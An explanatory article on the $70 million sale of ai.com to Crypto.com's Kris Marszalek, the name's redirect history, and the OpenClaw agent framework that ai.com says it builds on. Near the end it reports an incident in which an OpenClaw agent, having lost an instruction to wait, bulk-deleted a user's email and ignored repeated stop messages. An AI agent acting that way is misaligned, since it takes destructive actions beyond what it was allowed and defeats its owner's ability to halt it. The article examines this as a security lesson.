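# The launch of ai.com and the $70 million purchase of its domain name

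## Web addresses, personal AI agents and Kris Marszalek

ai.com is a web address and, since February 2026, also the name of a company that promises its customers personal AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending a message or using an application, to complete a task. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, bought the address in April 2025 for a reported $70 million. On 8 February 2026 he advertised it during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, and the traffic briefly brought the site down. Visitors who got through could reserve a handle, a username in the form ai.com/username, but they could not use an agent. At the end of September 2026 the company said it was still building in "stealth mode". In mid-October its homepage, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*,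 still carried a "beta" label and an invitation to claim a username.

### What the buyer of a domain name gets

A domain name is a web address such as ai.com, and strictly speaking nobody owns one. The holder, or registrant, has a contract with a registrar, a company that sells registrations to the public. The registrar has agreements with the registry operator, which keeps the master list of names with a given ending, and with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system. More than two thousand registrars are accredited, according to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), and many also work through resellers.

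A domain registration usually lasts one to ten years, according to ICANN's *Renewing Domain Names* (2018), after which the holder has to renew or risk losing the name, along with any website or email service that depends on it. ICANN caps the unexpired term at ten years, so holders cannot pay further ahead than that. If a holder lets a name lapse and the registrar deletes it, the holder has 30 days to restore it. Otherwise, the name spends five days in a "pending delete" state and then goes to whoever registers it first (ICANN, 2018). In practice, a holder who keeps paying keeps the name indefinitely. Marszalek's $70 million therefore bought the right to keep renewing ai.com. Renewing an ordinary .com name costs perhaps ten or twenty dollars a year.

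The gap between those two sums comes from scarcity. Each name can have only one holder at a time, and early registrants took the short, common words under .com decades ago. A company that wants one of those words has to persuade its holder to sell. Once they agree on a price, the company pays the holder and the registrar records the change.

Many large domain sales go through a broker, who finds a buyer or approaches a holder, carries offers between them (often without telling one side who the other is) and takes a commission. An escrow service often holds the money until the seller has transferred the registration. Neither party has to publish the price, so most figures for big sales come from participants who chose to disclose them. The $70 million figure for ai.com came from the deal's broker, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto.com Founder Buys AI.com in 'Largest Domain Purchase in History'*,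 which cites the Financial Times.

The holder of a domain name also decides where it leads. The holder changes the settings through the registrar, which passes the change on to the registry, according to ICANN's training material for registrants. A common arrangement is a redirect, which sends visitors from one web address to another. The browser looks up the first address and contacts its server. The server returns a short code meaning "moved" and a second address instead of a page, and the browser then loads that address, usually too fast for the visitor to notice.

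The owner of a domain name can redirect it to a company's website without that company's agreement or knowledge, and can switch it to a competitor's website the same day. A redirect is therefore poor evidence of who owns a name, which matters for the earlier history of ai.com.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. It can draft a message asking a dentist to move an appointment, but the user still has to find the dentist's email address, send the message, read the reply and update the calendar.

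An agent contains the same sort of large language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, but the program around the model is different. It supplies a list of tools, which are operations the program can run on a computer, such as searching the calendar, opening a web page or sending a message. When the model outputs a call to one of these tools, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next output. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or a question for the user.

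An agent needs only a message channel to receive a request like "Move Thursday's dentist appointment to an afternoon next week." OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Marszalek said ai.com implements, uses ordinary messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to BBC Science Focus' *Calls, bills and life admin taken care of*.

The request does not identify the dentist, so a sensible first step is to search the calendar, which the agent needs permission to read. The search finds an entry for Thursday at 10:30 that gives only the name of the practice. On the next pass, the model searches the user's email. In most set-ups this requires read access to the whole mailbox, because the relevant message cannot be identified in advance. The search finds last month's confirmation, which has a link to a booking page.

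The agent needs a browser to open the page, and to go further it needs the user's password or a session in which the user has already logged in. The page lists openings on Tuesday at 3:00 and Wednesday at 4:30. The agent checks the calendar again and finds a meeting on Tuesday, so only the Wednesday opening is left.

Up to this point the agent has only read things. Pressing the button that moves the appointment requires a different kind of access, because the agent now acts in the user's name and the old slot may go to another patient within minutes. The agent can be designed to ask the user first, which is more cautious but slower than going ahead. After pressing the button, it has to read the next page to check that the booking went through. It then writes the new time into the calendar, which requires permission to edit as well as read, and sends the user a summary. If the practice takes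 changes only by telephone, the agent also needs a voice and a phone number. BBC Science Focus mentions people who have given OpenClaw both so that it can book restaurants.

So one small errand requires access to the calendar, the mailbox and a logged-in browser, plus authority to make commitments for the user. An agent gets the most done when it has access to every account and can act without approval, but, as BBC Science Focus points out, everything it can reach is at risk if something goes wrong. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, whereas an agent that misreads the booking page may cancel Thursday's booking without making a new one.

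Hardware is also an obstacle, because an agent that should respond at any hour needs a computer that is always on. Early OpenClaw users often bought a separate machine for it, and Apple's Mac mini was a favourite. ai.com's homepage describes an agent "with its own computer", which would spare customers that purchase and most of the set-up, though they would still face the decision about passwords and mailboxes. ai.com would also have competitors. By October 2026, MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* listed OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark as personal agents that already ran errands, read email and shopped for their users.

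### Marszalek and the purchase of crypto.com

Before cryptocurrency, Marszalek worked in online retail and payments. He founded several companies, including the e-commerce platform Beecrazy, which he sold to iBuy Group in 2013, and then ran the online discount retailer Ensogo, according to MIT FinTech's speaker biography, *Kris Marszalek*. The biography does not say how Ensogo ended. Protos' *Crypto.com is in big trouble*, a hostile article from a site that covers the cryptocurrency industry, reports that Ensogo, which was listed on the stock market in Australia, collapsed completely, along with Beecrazy. Marszalek has also spoken publicly about an even earlier business failure, some twenty years ago, and believes its lessons made him the operator he became, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto.com CEO addresses FUD,says he 'has nothing to hide'*.

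In 2016 Kris Marszalek and three co-founders started Monaco Technologies in Hong Kong. The company planned to issue a Visa card for spending cryptocurrency. Two years later it bought the domain name crypto.com and renamed itself Crypto.com.

The seller was Matt Blaze, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on cryptography, the science of codes. He registered the address in 1993, when "crypto" meant cryptography. For years Blaze said the name was not for sale. He particularly did not want a cryptocurrency business to have it, and DNJournal (2018), a trade publication on domain sales, quotes him as saying that many cryptocurrencies "are scams". In *Exhaustive Search has Moved*, Blaze writes that he changed his mind because the offers kept growing, a few of them were "attention-getting", and holding on made less and less sense. He kept the terms confidential.

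The best-supported figure for what Monaco paid for crypto.com is $12 million. The news outlet Cheddar reported it in 2018 from a source involved in the transaction, and Marszalek gave the same number in a video interview after the ai.com purchase became public, according to Silver's *Crypto.com was Acquired for $12 Million*. Private domain sales rarely get stronger confirmation than two matching accounts from participants, given eight years apart. The most common guess in the trade at the time of the sale was $5 million to $10 million, a range Gizmodo repeated in its report on ai.com. Marszalek also said that the price, paid during a slump in cryptocurrency prices, was roughly a third of the company's capital, but he is the only source for that detail.

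### The arena and the first Super Bowl advertisement

In November 2021, three years after taking its name, Crypto.com agreed to put that name on the Staples Center, the Los Angeles arena where the Lakers play basketball, for 20 years. Neither side published the terms. Greg Beacham of the Associated Press reported $700 million, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. *Goodbye, Staples Center. Hello, Crypto.com Arena* (2021), in the Los Angeles Times, reported "more than $700 million" from its own unnamed sources. The figure is probably right, but it is a commitment spread over 20 years, or about $35 million a year. That was still a lot for naming rights. FTX, a rival exchange, had agreed to pay $135 million over 19 years to name the arena in Miami. Marszalek, who had never been to a game at the Staples Center, told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted Crypto.com to become a top-20 brand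 within three to five years, alongside Nike and Apple.

In *Crypto.com hires LeBron James in its $1 billion bid*, Lau (2022) counts a further $100 million for a series of commercials led by the actor Matt Damon and $400 million for sports sponsorships, including Formula 1 and the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The arena brings the total to $1.2 billion, more than half of it spread over two decades. The company could afford this spending while its market boomed. Marszalek put its revenue for April to June 2021 at $500 million.

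Crypto.com's first Super Bowl commercial followed in February 2022. In it, the basketball player LeBron James meets his 18-year-old self and advises him to call his own shots, according to reports from the days after the game, including Payment Expert's *LeBron James stars in crypto.com debut Super Bowl commercial* (2022) and Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Spots Are Stars in First-Ever Crypto Super Bowl* (2022). Later accounts often get this wrong. *Crypto.com is suddenly one of the world's top exchanges* (Roberts, 2025) says that the Damon commercial, with its slogan "Fortune favors the brave", ran during that game, but the Damon campaign began in October 2021. Engadget's *The Crypto.com guy bought AI.com (and a Super Bowl ad)* correctly distinguishes the two. NBC, the broadcaster, charged as much as $7 million for some 30-second slots that year. The amount Crypto.com paid for its slot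 is not public.

The timing was poor because Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, had already lost nearly 40 percent of their value between November and the end of January, and they kept falling. Crypto.com laid off staff, and its token, CRO, fell 88 percent from its late November 2021 level, according to Protos. People mocked the Damon commercial for years.

Crypto.com survived and, on most measures, grew. The Los Angeles Times put its users at 10 million in 2021. The ai.com press release, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI* (2026), claims more than 150 million for Crypto.com. (Definitions of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, vary, but it broadly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) In July 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities invested $400 million in Crypto.com at a valuation of $20 billion, according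 to PYMNTS's *Citadel Securities Takes $400 Million Stake in Crypto.com* (2026). Marszalek remained chief executive of Crypto.com while also running ai.com and a third company, OG.com, according to his byline on *Crypto.com founder* (2026), an opinion article he wrote for Fortune that September.

Marszalek has compared ai.com to Crypto.com himself. In remarks to the Financial Times quoted by Gizmodo, he said that Crypto.com started out among about a thousand exchanges and "somehow managed to make it work", and that ai.com would work "one way or another". It is unclear how much the name and the advertising explain Crypto.com's success. Roberts credits them with making the brand familiar, but also writes that the company had never been a major player in trading until 2024, six years after it bought the name and two years after the James commercial. That year its trading volume grew roughly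 tenfold and it rose from thirteenth to third among centralised exchanges, according to the research site CoinGecko. The explanations Roberts collected for the surge have little to do with television advertising. The company mainly credited new products for professional traders. Outside analysts pointed to market makers (firms that trade constantly to keep a market liquid) and perhaps Crypto.com's in-house trading desk. The analysts found the numbers puzzling, and one thought it possible, though less likely, that sham trades had inflated them.

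Viewers of the ai.com commercial could only reserve a username, whereas viewers of Crypto.com's commercial with LeBron James could open an account and trade. Crypto.com already had 3,000 employees, an exchange and a payment card by the time it bought its Super Bowl slot and the naming rights to its arena.

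## How ai.com came to be sold for $70 million

According to the public registration record, ai.com was first registered on 4 May 1993. That date stays the same when a domain changes hands, so it doesn't show who has held the name since. The oldest copies of the site in the Internet Archive, a library of past web pages, are from 1996, when it belonged to Advanced Instruments Corporation, a company in Littleton, Colorado, that provided technical services to businesses. The company presumably chose the address for its initials. It was probably also the 1993 registrant, but the archived copies start too late to prove it.

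The company kept its site there until about the turn of the century. ai.com carried news about artificial intelligence by the late 2000s and a for-sale notice by 2019, according to Mixxevi's *Whoever owns AI.com keeps trolling big tech, now redirects to Google Gemini*, which traces the site through archived copies. By then the domain belonged to Future Media Architects, the company through which the Kuwaiti collector Thunayan Khalid Al-Ghanim held his domain names. MattTheOne, a pseudonymous contributor to the domain forum NamePros, wrote that Future Media Architects bought ai.com in the early 2000s, but gave no evidence for the date.

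### The sale in 2021

Saw.com, a brokerage founded by Jeffrey Gabriel, put ai.com up for sale in 2019. The price under discussion had at one point been around $3 million, according to Hartzer (2026), in *AI.com Sells for $70 Million and Shatters Every Domain Name Record Ever*. At the end of September 2021, Elliot Silver, who publishes a website for domain investors, received an automatic alert that the name had moved from the registrar Uniregistry to Google's registrar. Gabriel confirmed to him that Future Media Architects had sold it, as Silver reported in *AI.com Sold via Saw.com*. Gabriel would not give the price and described the buyer only as "someone in the NFT space". NFTs are digital certificates of ownership, traded with cryptocurrency. The brokerage's notice of the sale, Gabriel's *AI.com Has Sold* (2021), is dated 30 September.

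Neither side has published what the buyer paid in the first sale. Many later accounts say about $11 million, which was the asking price as Silver understood it. Hartzer writes that the price rose roughly sevenfold between the two sales, which implies about $10 million for the first. So $11 million is probably close, and if anything a little high, since buyers seldom pay more than the asking price.

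The 2021 buyer was almost certainly Arsyan Ismail, a Malaysian technology entrepreneur and early adopter of Bitcoin. *GetYourDomain.com Brokers the $70 Million Sale of AI.com* (2026), a press release from the brokerage that sold the name for him in 2025, identifies him as the seller. George Kirikos and Bill Patterson, who follow domain sales, linked him to the 2021 purchase. *The Malaysian Who Sold AI.com For US$70 million, Did Not Purchase it* (2026), on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, summarises their findings. The name came up for sale in early 2025, before anyone had a reason to argue about the purchase date. At that time, *AI.com up for sale with a $100 million price tag*, on the news page of Russia's domain registry, cctld.ru, reported that the unnamed owner had bought it from Future Media Architects in 2021.

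Hartzer gives a different account of the buyer, saying that Saw.com sold ai.com to the same person who "later sold Crypto.com to Kris Marszalek". This cannot be right, because Matt Blaze sold crypto.com in 2018, three years before Saw.com found a buyer for ai.com, and nothing connects Blaze with ai.com. Hartzer most likely confused the two domains, since the 2021 buyer later sold ai.com to Marszalek, the founder of Crypto.com. Hartzer also says both 2025 brokers represented the seller, although one represented the buyer.

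### The ten-year-old with the credit card

A more colourful story spread around the world in the week of the Super Bowl. In the version Malay Mail (2026) published on 10 February, Arsyan bought ai.com in 1993, aged ten, because the letters matched his initials. He charged the $100 to his mother's credit card, and she was baffled to see it on her statement. At least the core of this story came from Arsyan himself, who told the Malaysian news site SAYS on 9 February that he bought the name with a credit card in 1993.

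His age fits the story, since he was 43 in 2026, but very little else does. Registering a .com name was free in 1993. Network Solutions, which then handled .com registrations, began charging in 1995, and its first fee was $100 for two years, which may be where the figure in the story comes from. The first credit card purchase over the internet was in late 1993 or August 1994, depending on which one counts as the first. The public in Malaysia could not buy internet access until 1995, according to Lowyat.NET. Fong Choong Fook, a cybersecurity executive, told SAYS that applicants in the mid-1990s had to fill out a form, return it by email and then arrange payment, and he wondered how a Malaysian child would have managed that. The archived pages are stronger evidence against the story, because they show an American company using the address in 1996.

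As evidence that he had owned ai.com, Arsyan showed SAYS a record that listed Squarespace as the registrar. In SAYS's *IT Experts Cast Doubt On Malaysian's Claim Of Buying AI Dot Com* (2026), the software developer Colin Charles calls this questionable because Squarespace did not exist in 1993. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a registration record shows the current registrar, which may not be the first. Squarespace took over Google's registrar business in 2023, so it would be expected to appear in the record of a domain that moved to Google in 2021. The record is good evidence that Arsyan held ai.com, but it doesn't show when he got it.

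The trade press rejected the $100 story at once because it had covered the 2021 sale at the time. LatestLY's fact check, *Did Malaysian Entrepreneur Arysan Ismail Buy AI.com Domain for INR 300*, rated the story false on 14 February. SAYS asked Arsyan for comment but had not heard back when it published. The part about the initials may well be true, because he had said the same thing anonymously a year earlier, without mentioning 1993.

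### Five redirects and the sales that never happened

Arsyan did not build his own website on ai.com. From February 2023, the address redirected visitors to other people's sites, and reporters repeatedly mistook the owners of those sites for the owner of ai.com.

The name ai.com first redirected visitors to ChatGPT. On 17 February 2023 Mashable wrote that OpenAI had "evidently" acquired the name, in an article available as Creative Collaboration's *AI.com domain evidently acquired by OpenAI, takes users straight to ChatGPT* (2023). Analytics India Magazine's *ChatGPT Becomes Synonymous With 'AI' Literally* reported the purchase without that qualification. In *AI.com Now Forwarding to ChatGPT Website*, Silver thought a purchase by OpenAI would make sense, but he found from technical records that ai.com and openai.com used different registrars and different hosting for their address records.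 He concluded that nobody outside the deal knew who owned the name.

At the beginning of August 2023 the address switched to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. Analytics India Magazine's *Musk Buys AI.com From OpenAI* announced a sale in its headline, but a note added on 3 August said there was no proof of any transaction. Futurism wrote that the name had changed owners "yet again". AI Business' *Did Elon Musk Just Buy ChatGPT's Domain Name?* said that OpenAI had bought it from Google five months earlier for a rumoured $11 million, and that Musk had probably paid more. Those details probably arose because Google was the registrar and Future Media Architects had asked for $11 million in 2021. The Decoder's *Did Elon Musk outbid OpenAI in the great AI.com domain showdown?* doubted that OpenAI had ever owned the name, because it was on bad terms with Musk and unlikely to sell to him.

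Around 20 February 2024, ai.com began redirecting to a YouTube video by the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, known as MKBHD, about AI-generated video. Analytics India Magazine's *Why ai.com redirects to MKBHD YouTube's page* (2024) first named Brownlee as the domain's latest buyer. The magazine corrected this on 22 February, but the article still says the domain passed from OpenAI's Sam Altman to Elon Musk, and cites an unnamed employee of Musk's social network, X, as confirming that X owned it. Brownlee said he did not own the domain.

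The video stayed at the address for about nine days. On 29 February, the address switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and on 15 March, Schoon (2024) wrote in *You can access Google Gemini by going to 'ai.com'* that Google "seemingly" owned the name. He had found a Google contact address in the registration record. But as he noted, names registered through Google Domains typically showed that address, so the record would have looked the same for any customer of that service.

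By early 2025, ai.com redirected to its last destination, DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable model was then in the news. The American Bazaar still wrote that several major technology companies had owned the domain over the years, but it also noted that the owner was in Kuala Lumpur. That location, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also found in the registration record, was the first widely reported clue to the real owner.

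There is no record that any of these companies bought the name. It is less clear whether any of them paid for the traffic. The Decoder thought the owner had probably sold the redirect to OpenAI and then to xAI. Charles told SAYS that a lease was possible, though Arsyan might equally have redirected the name to raise its value. Raising the value seems the more likely motive, because it is hard to see why anyone would pay for a nine-day redirect to a YouTube video, and each switch brought new articles about ai.com at no cost to its owner.

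The habit carried some risk. When Arsyan's broker advertised the name while it still led to DeepSeek, a member of a Canadian domain forum warned in the thread *One of the most exciting developments in the digital world today* that he was "courting a UDRP". Under the UDRP procedure, a trademark owner can win a domain name from a holder who registered and uses it in bad faith, but must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark. That would have been difficult with two letters that stand for a whole field.

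### The deal of April 2025

Arsyan's broker was Larry Fischer of GetYourDomain.com, who had sold messenger.com to Facebook and teams.com to Microsoft. At the start of March 2025, The Information reported that Fischer was about to take offers for ai.com and thought it could fetch more than $100 million. Ron Jackson, the editor of DNJournal, spoke to Fischer and the owner, who stayed anonymous, for *AI.com Broker Larry Fischer and the Domain's Owner Comment* (2025). Fischer told him that offers above $30 million had already come in. Fischer named Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun as the kind of buyer he had in mind.

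The sale closed in April, at 30 percent below the asking price. John Mauriello of DomainAssets.com, who specialises in buying domain names without revealing the client's identity, represented Marszalek. Fischer's son Jeff helped on the selling side. Arsyan has said little about the negotiations, but he told Malay Mail that a seller should not "over-negotiate" with very rich buyers or try to bait them.

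That spring, people in the domain trade knew that ai.com had sold, but not to whom or for how much. A contributor to another forum thread, *AI.com*, noticed that the country in the registration record had changed from Malaysia to Hong Kong, where Marszalek had started his first cryptocurrency company. Others suspected that the transfer was staged to create a buzz. The buyer and price stayed secret for about ten months. On Friday 6 February 2026, two days before the Super Bowl, the Financial Times published the story as an exclusive and Marszalek announced on X that he was the buyer, according to *AI.com Sold for $70 Million in Biggest Domain Name Sale Ever Recorded* (Jackson, 2026).

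The $70 million figure comes mainly from Fischer, the broker. He confirmed to the Financial Times both the price and that the buyer had paid entirely in cryptocurrency, according to Kirui (2026) in *$70M for AI.com Domain*. He also posted the figure on LinkedIn, according to Silver in *AI.com Acquired by Crypto.com Founder for $70 Million*. Marszalek's announcement omitted the price, according to MENA TECH, but he has not disputed it. Fischer was in a position to know the price, though he also benefits from a record sale because his business depends on his reputation for high prices. The figure is unlikely to be badly wrong.

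No public document shows the contract, the escrow record or the payment. It is also unclear whether Marszalek or his company paid. Jackson wrote that the company was the buyer. Strategic Revenue's *AI.com and the $70 Million Domain Name Sale That Redefines the Market* reports that Marszalek appears to have bought the name personally, which fits his post on X ("I purchased ai.com in April").

The form of payment adds some uncertainty to the dollar figure. Bitcoin traded between roughly $75,000 and $95,000 in April 2025, so an amount worth $70 million at the month's low would have been worth almost $89 million at its high. If the contract fixed a number of coins, the $70 million figure depends on the date chosen to value them, which would hardly matter if the contract set the price in dollars and the parties converted it at closing.

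Arsyan, the seller, had also paid in cryptocurrency when he bought the name in 2021, so his return "wasn't quite what it seems", according to Domain Name Wire's *AI.com before the $70 million sale* (2026). Bitcoin's price roughly doubled between the two sales. If he paid with $11 million in bitcoin, those coins would have been worth about $22 million by April 2025, and he sold the name for around three times that. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, lost value over the same period, so the purchase looks even better if he paid in ether.

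### The offer Marszalek says he refused

Marszalek says he could have resold the name at a large profit. He told the Financial Times that he had received offers of "an absolutely insane amount of money". In an interview on 10 February, he said that one offer, made on the day the purchase closed, was for more than $500 million and that he believed he could have pushed it to $1 billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Kris Marszalek bought ai.com for $70M, turned down a $500M flip offer* (2026).

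The only source for the $500 million offer is Marszalek, who has not named the bidder and benefits if people think the name is worth seven times what he paid. The timing is also odd. Fischer had been advertising ai.com for weeks at $100 million, with coverage in the technology press, so anyone willing to pay $500 million in April could have bought it for a fifth of that in March. Since the buyer's identity was secret, the bidder must also have learned very quickly whom to approach. The bidder may have been a rival who arrived late and went through one of the brokers, or the offer may have been an informal proposal or one to pay in shares or tokens of doubtful value. Without a name or a document, the offer is poor evidence of what ai.com would sell for.

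### Which record ai.com broke

News reports agree that the sale set a record but differ on which sale held the record before it. Jackson, Fischer and most of the domain trade say it was voice.com, which the blockchain company Block.one bought for $30 million in 2019. TechSpot's *At $70 million, AI.com is now the most expensive domain name* and TechRadar's *Biggest ever website domain deal sees AI.com bought by Crypto.com founder* (2026) say it was carinsurance.com, at $49.7 million, and also rank vacationrentals.com, at $35 million, above voice.com.

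The lists differ because they count different things. Jackson's record is for an "all-cash domain-only sale", with no business included. The marketing company that bought carinsurance.com in 2010 got a working insurance website along with the address, and nobody can say how much of the $49.7 million was for the name. Some lists put cars.com at the top with $872.3 million, but that is an accounting value, not a price anyone paid for the address. When one company buys another, the buyer's accountants have to divide the price among the things it acquired, including the brand, and $872.3 million was the share they assigned here after the media group Gannett took full control of the Cars.com business in 2014.

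ai.com sold for more than every other name on these lists except cars.com. The sale passes half of Jackson's test because it did not include a business, but fails the other half because Marszalek did not pay cash. The price of voice.com is better documented, because its seller, the software company MicroStrategy, was publicly traded and announced the price itself.

All these sums are far above ordinary domain prices. SIDN's *Global Domain Report 2026* (2026) presents resale figures in which the median price was $800 and the largest sale was gx.com at $1.2 million. Those figures do not include the ai.com sale.

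The closest comparison is chat.com, another short name that describes what AI companies sell, which Fischer also brokered. Dharmesh Shah, a co-founder of the software company HubSpot, bought it for $15.5 million and soon resold it. In November 2024 Altman posted just the address on X, and it led to ChatGPT (Gutierrez, 2024). PC Gamer's *OpenAI has bought the URL of what used to be an adult* points out that OpenAI paid more than $15.5 million, since Shah has said he made a profit. OpenAI declined to give the price, and Shah hinted that he was paid in OpenAI shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Chat.com and redirects it to ChatGPT*. Marszalek therefore paid about four and a half times the last known price of chat.com. OpenAI used chat.com only as a second address for ChatGPT, which people already knew by its own name.

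### Whether the name is worth the money

Marszalek regards AI as one of the largest technological waves of the next 10 to 20 years, and the name as a way to stand out once many companies offer much the same product. He told his interviewer that some four billion people will eventually have an AI assistant. On that view, a name that everyone can remember and spell saves a little money on every customer for two decades, and a rival cannot copy it. He can also point to crypto.com as a precedent. Fischer likewise argues that "there are no substitutes" for assets like this.

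There are much cheaper substitutes, though. Addresses ending in .ai, which belong to the Caribbean island of Anguilla, have become normal for AI companies. Hogan Lovells' *AI reaches the 1 million mark* lists cloud.ai at $600,000 and you.ai at $700,000, about a hundredth of the price of ai.com. A good product may not need even a .ai address. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world at chat.openai.com, an awkward address that cost OpenAI nothing extra. It moved to chatgpt.com only after its name was famous, as Silver describes in *OpenAI Now Using ChatGPT.com*.

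None of the large AI companies bought ai.com, which also counts against the price. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to CryptoNewz (2026), so any of them could easily have afforded $70 million, and Fischer had been openly courting buyers of that size. But they may have had less use for the domain than a newcomer that needed attention, since they already owned famous names.

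A domain name does not wear out, so if Marszalek can resell ai.com for the $70 million he paid, its real cost is the return he could have earned on the money elsewhere. At a 10 percent cost of capital, that is $7 million a year. If each subscriber yields $10 a month after costs, or $120 a year, ai.com needs roughly 58,000 subscribers to cover that cost. The 10 percent and $10 figures are illustrative and do not come from ai.com's accounts.

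Only subscribers who come because of the name count towards that total. If a service would have attracted 200,000 people at a cheap address, it needs 258,000 at ai.com. It must also cover advertising and any fall in the domain's resale price. If ai.com loses half its value over ten years, the loss averages $3.5 million a year, which takes another 29,000 subscribers to cover. These numbers are not large for a popular consumer service.

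These figures become large if the $500 million offer was real. By refusing it, Marszalek in effect chose to keep $500 million invested in a web address. At the same 10 percent, that costs $50 million a year, which would take about 417,000 subscribers to cover.

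## OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind the product

On the evening of the Super Bowl, Marszalek wrote on X that ai.com was "the world's first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw". He said his company had made the software usable without technical skills "while hardening security to keep your data safe". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the post a week later. The post's ID number, included in Willison's link, encodes the time of posting, which was 00:59 UTC on 9 February, or 7:59 pm on 8 February on the US East Coast.

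Marszalek bought the domain name in April 2025, seven months before OpenClaw's first code was written in late November, so he must have had some other product in mind, or none. ai.com's developers had at most 75 days to work with OpenClaw before the Super Bowl, and only about two weeks if they discovered it when most people did, in late January. Two weeks is enough time to put a simpler sign-up page in front of OpenClaw, but very little time to make it secure. Willison thought the product looked like "vaporware", meaning software that a company advertises before it exists.

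### A weekend project with 196,000 stars

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built OpenClaw to help organise his own digital life, according to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026). Its original name was Warelay. It became Clawdbot in January, though many accounts say he first published it under that name. Clawdbot was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Anthropic asked him to change it. He renamed the agent Moltbot on 27 January, then OpenClaw about three days later because he did not like the sound of Moltbot.

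The project took off in the same week, helped by the opening of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars, it gained 25,000 stars in a single day in late January, according to O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books. Within two months it had more stars than React, a very widely used toolkit for building websites, which had taken more than a decade to collect as many. AFP put the count above 150,000 on 2 February. By 15 February, according to Willison, the project had 196,000 stars and 600 people had contributed code.

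The Super Bowl commercial made no visible difference to this growth. The Openclaw Newsletter listed 180,895 stars on 10 February, two days after the game, so the project gained roughly 3,000 a day over the next five days, slightly fewer than before the game. Stars are a weak measure of use, since giving one takes only a click. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls OpenClaw a powerful assistant for developers that needs careful security precautions and says it has inspired "more than its share of hype".

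In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone build a commercial product on it without payment or permission, so Marszalek's description of ai.com as an implementation of OpenClaw does not imply that he had an agreement with Steinberger.

### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the owner's computer or a rented server. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts around the gateway, which are easiest to understand by following a single request.

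Suppose the owner texts the agent on Telegram to ask which of today's emails need an answer. A channel adapter, a small program written for Telegram, receives the message, checks that the sender is on a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway puts it in the queue for that conversation. Another component then assembles the text for the language model, which includes standing instructions, notes from memory, instructions from any installed skills, the conversation so far and the new message.

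OpenClaw relies on a separate model chosen by the owner, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and sends the text to that provider over the internet. The owner can also run a smaller model at home. OpenClaw then follows the usual agent loop, carrying out the model's tool calls and returning the results to it. The tools can open web pages, read and write files and run commands on the computer, which covers nearly everything a person could do at the keyboard. OpenClaw sends the final answer back through Telegram.

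A language model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in ordinary text files on the owner's disk. One file describes the agent's character, another describes the owner, and others hold long-term notes and daily logs. OpenClaw inserts text from these files into each new request, so anyone who can edit them can change how the agent behaves.

The gateway also has a timer, so an OpenClaw agent can act without being sent a message. theagentstack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes an assistant that makes a phone call at three in the morning. The timer creates an event, the gateway queues it, the model runs as it would for a text message, and a tool places the call. In February 2026, Willison thought OpenClaw's main attraction over Anthropic's rival Claude Code was being able to schedule tasks like this and control the agent from a phone.

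A skill is a reusable package that adds an ability to an agent. In OpenClaw, it is a folder containing a text file with plain-language instructions for a task, such as summarising a spreadsheet, and sometimes a few scripts. Owners can write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026).

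### The gap for a hosted version

In early 2026, a user had to install OpenClaw from a command line, get an access key from a model provider, set up an account for the agent on a messaging app and keep a computer running. It was harder to decide who could message the agent and what it could access, because a wrong setting could give a stranger control of the computer. One of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini to try agents of this type but wrote that he was suspicious of running OpenClaw itself.

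OpenClaw has since become much easier to install. A single command now installs it and the software it depends on, according to its homepage, and there are apps for phones. But the foundation offers no hosted version, so users still have to supply and maintain a computer.

Other companies moved into this gap quickly. By April 2026 the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Volcano Engine had cloud services built on OpenClaw, and MiniMax advertised a ten-second set-up. On 8 February ai.com had no agent that the public could use, though Marszalek's "world's first" may have been true as a description of a plan.

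### Access to everything, and permission to act

OpenClaw's own security guide says there is no "perfectly secure" way to set up the agent and recommends starting with the least access that still works. The default settings are looser than that and let the agent run commands on the computer without asking. The developers chose this default because they assume that only a trusted owner gives the agent instructions.

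An agent with this much freedom can do damage even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to fit the model's limit, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

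Yue's safeguard failed because it was only a sentence in the model's input, which was lost when the conversation got long. A rule in the surrounding program that blocked deletion until the owner pressed a button would have stayed in force. OpenClaw can require this kind of approval before running commands, though the feature is off by default, and its phone apps now let owners approve actions remotely.

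### Prompt injection

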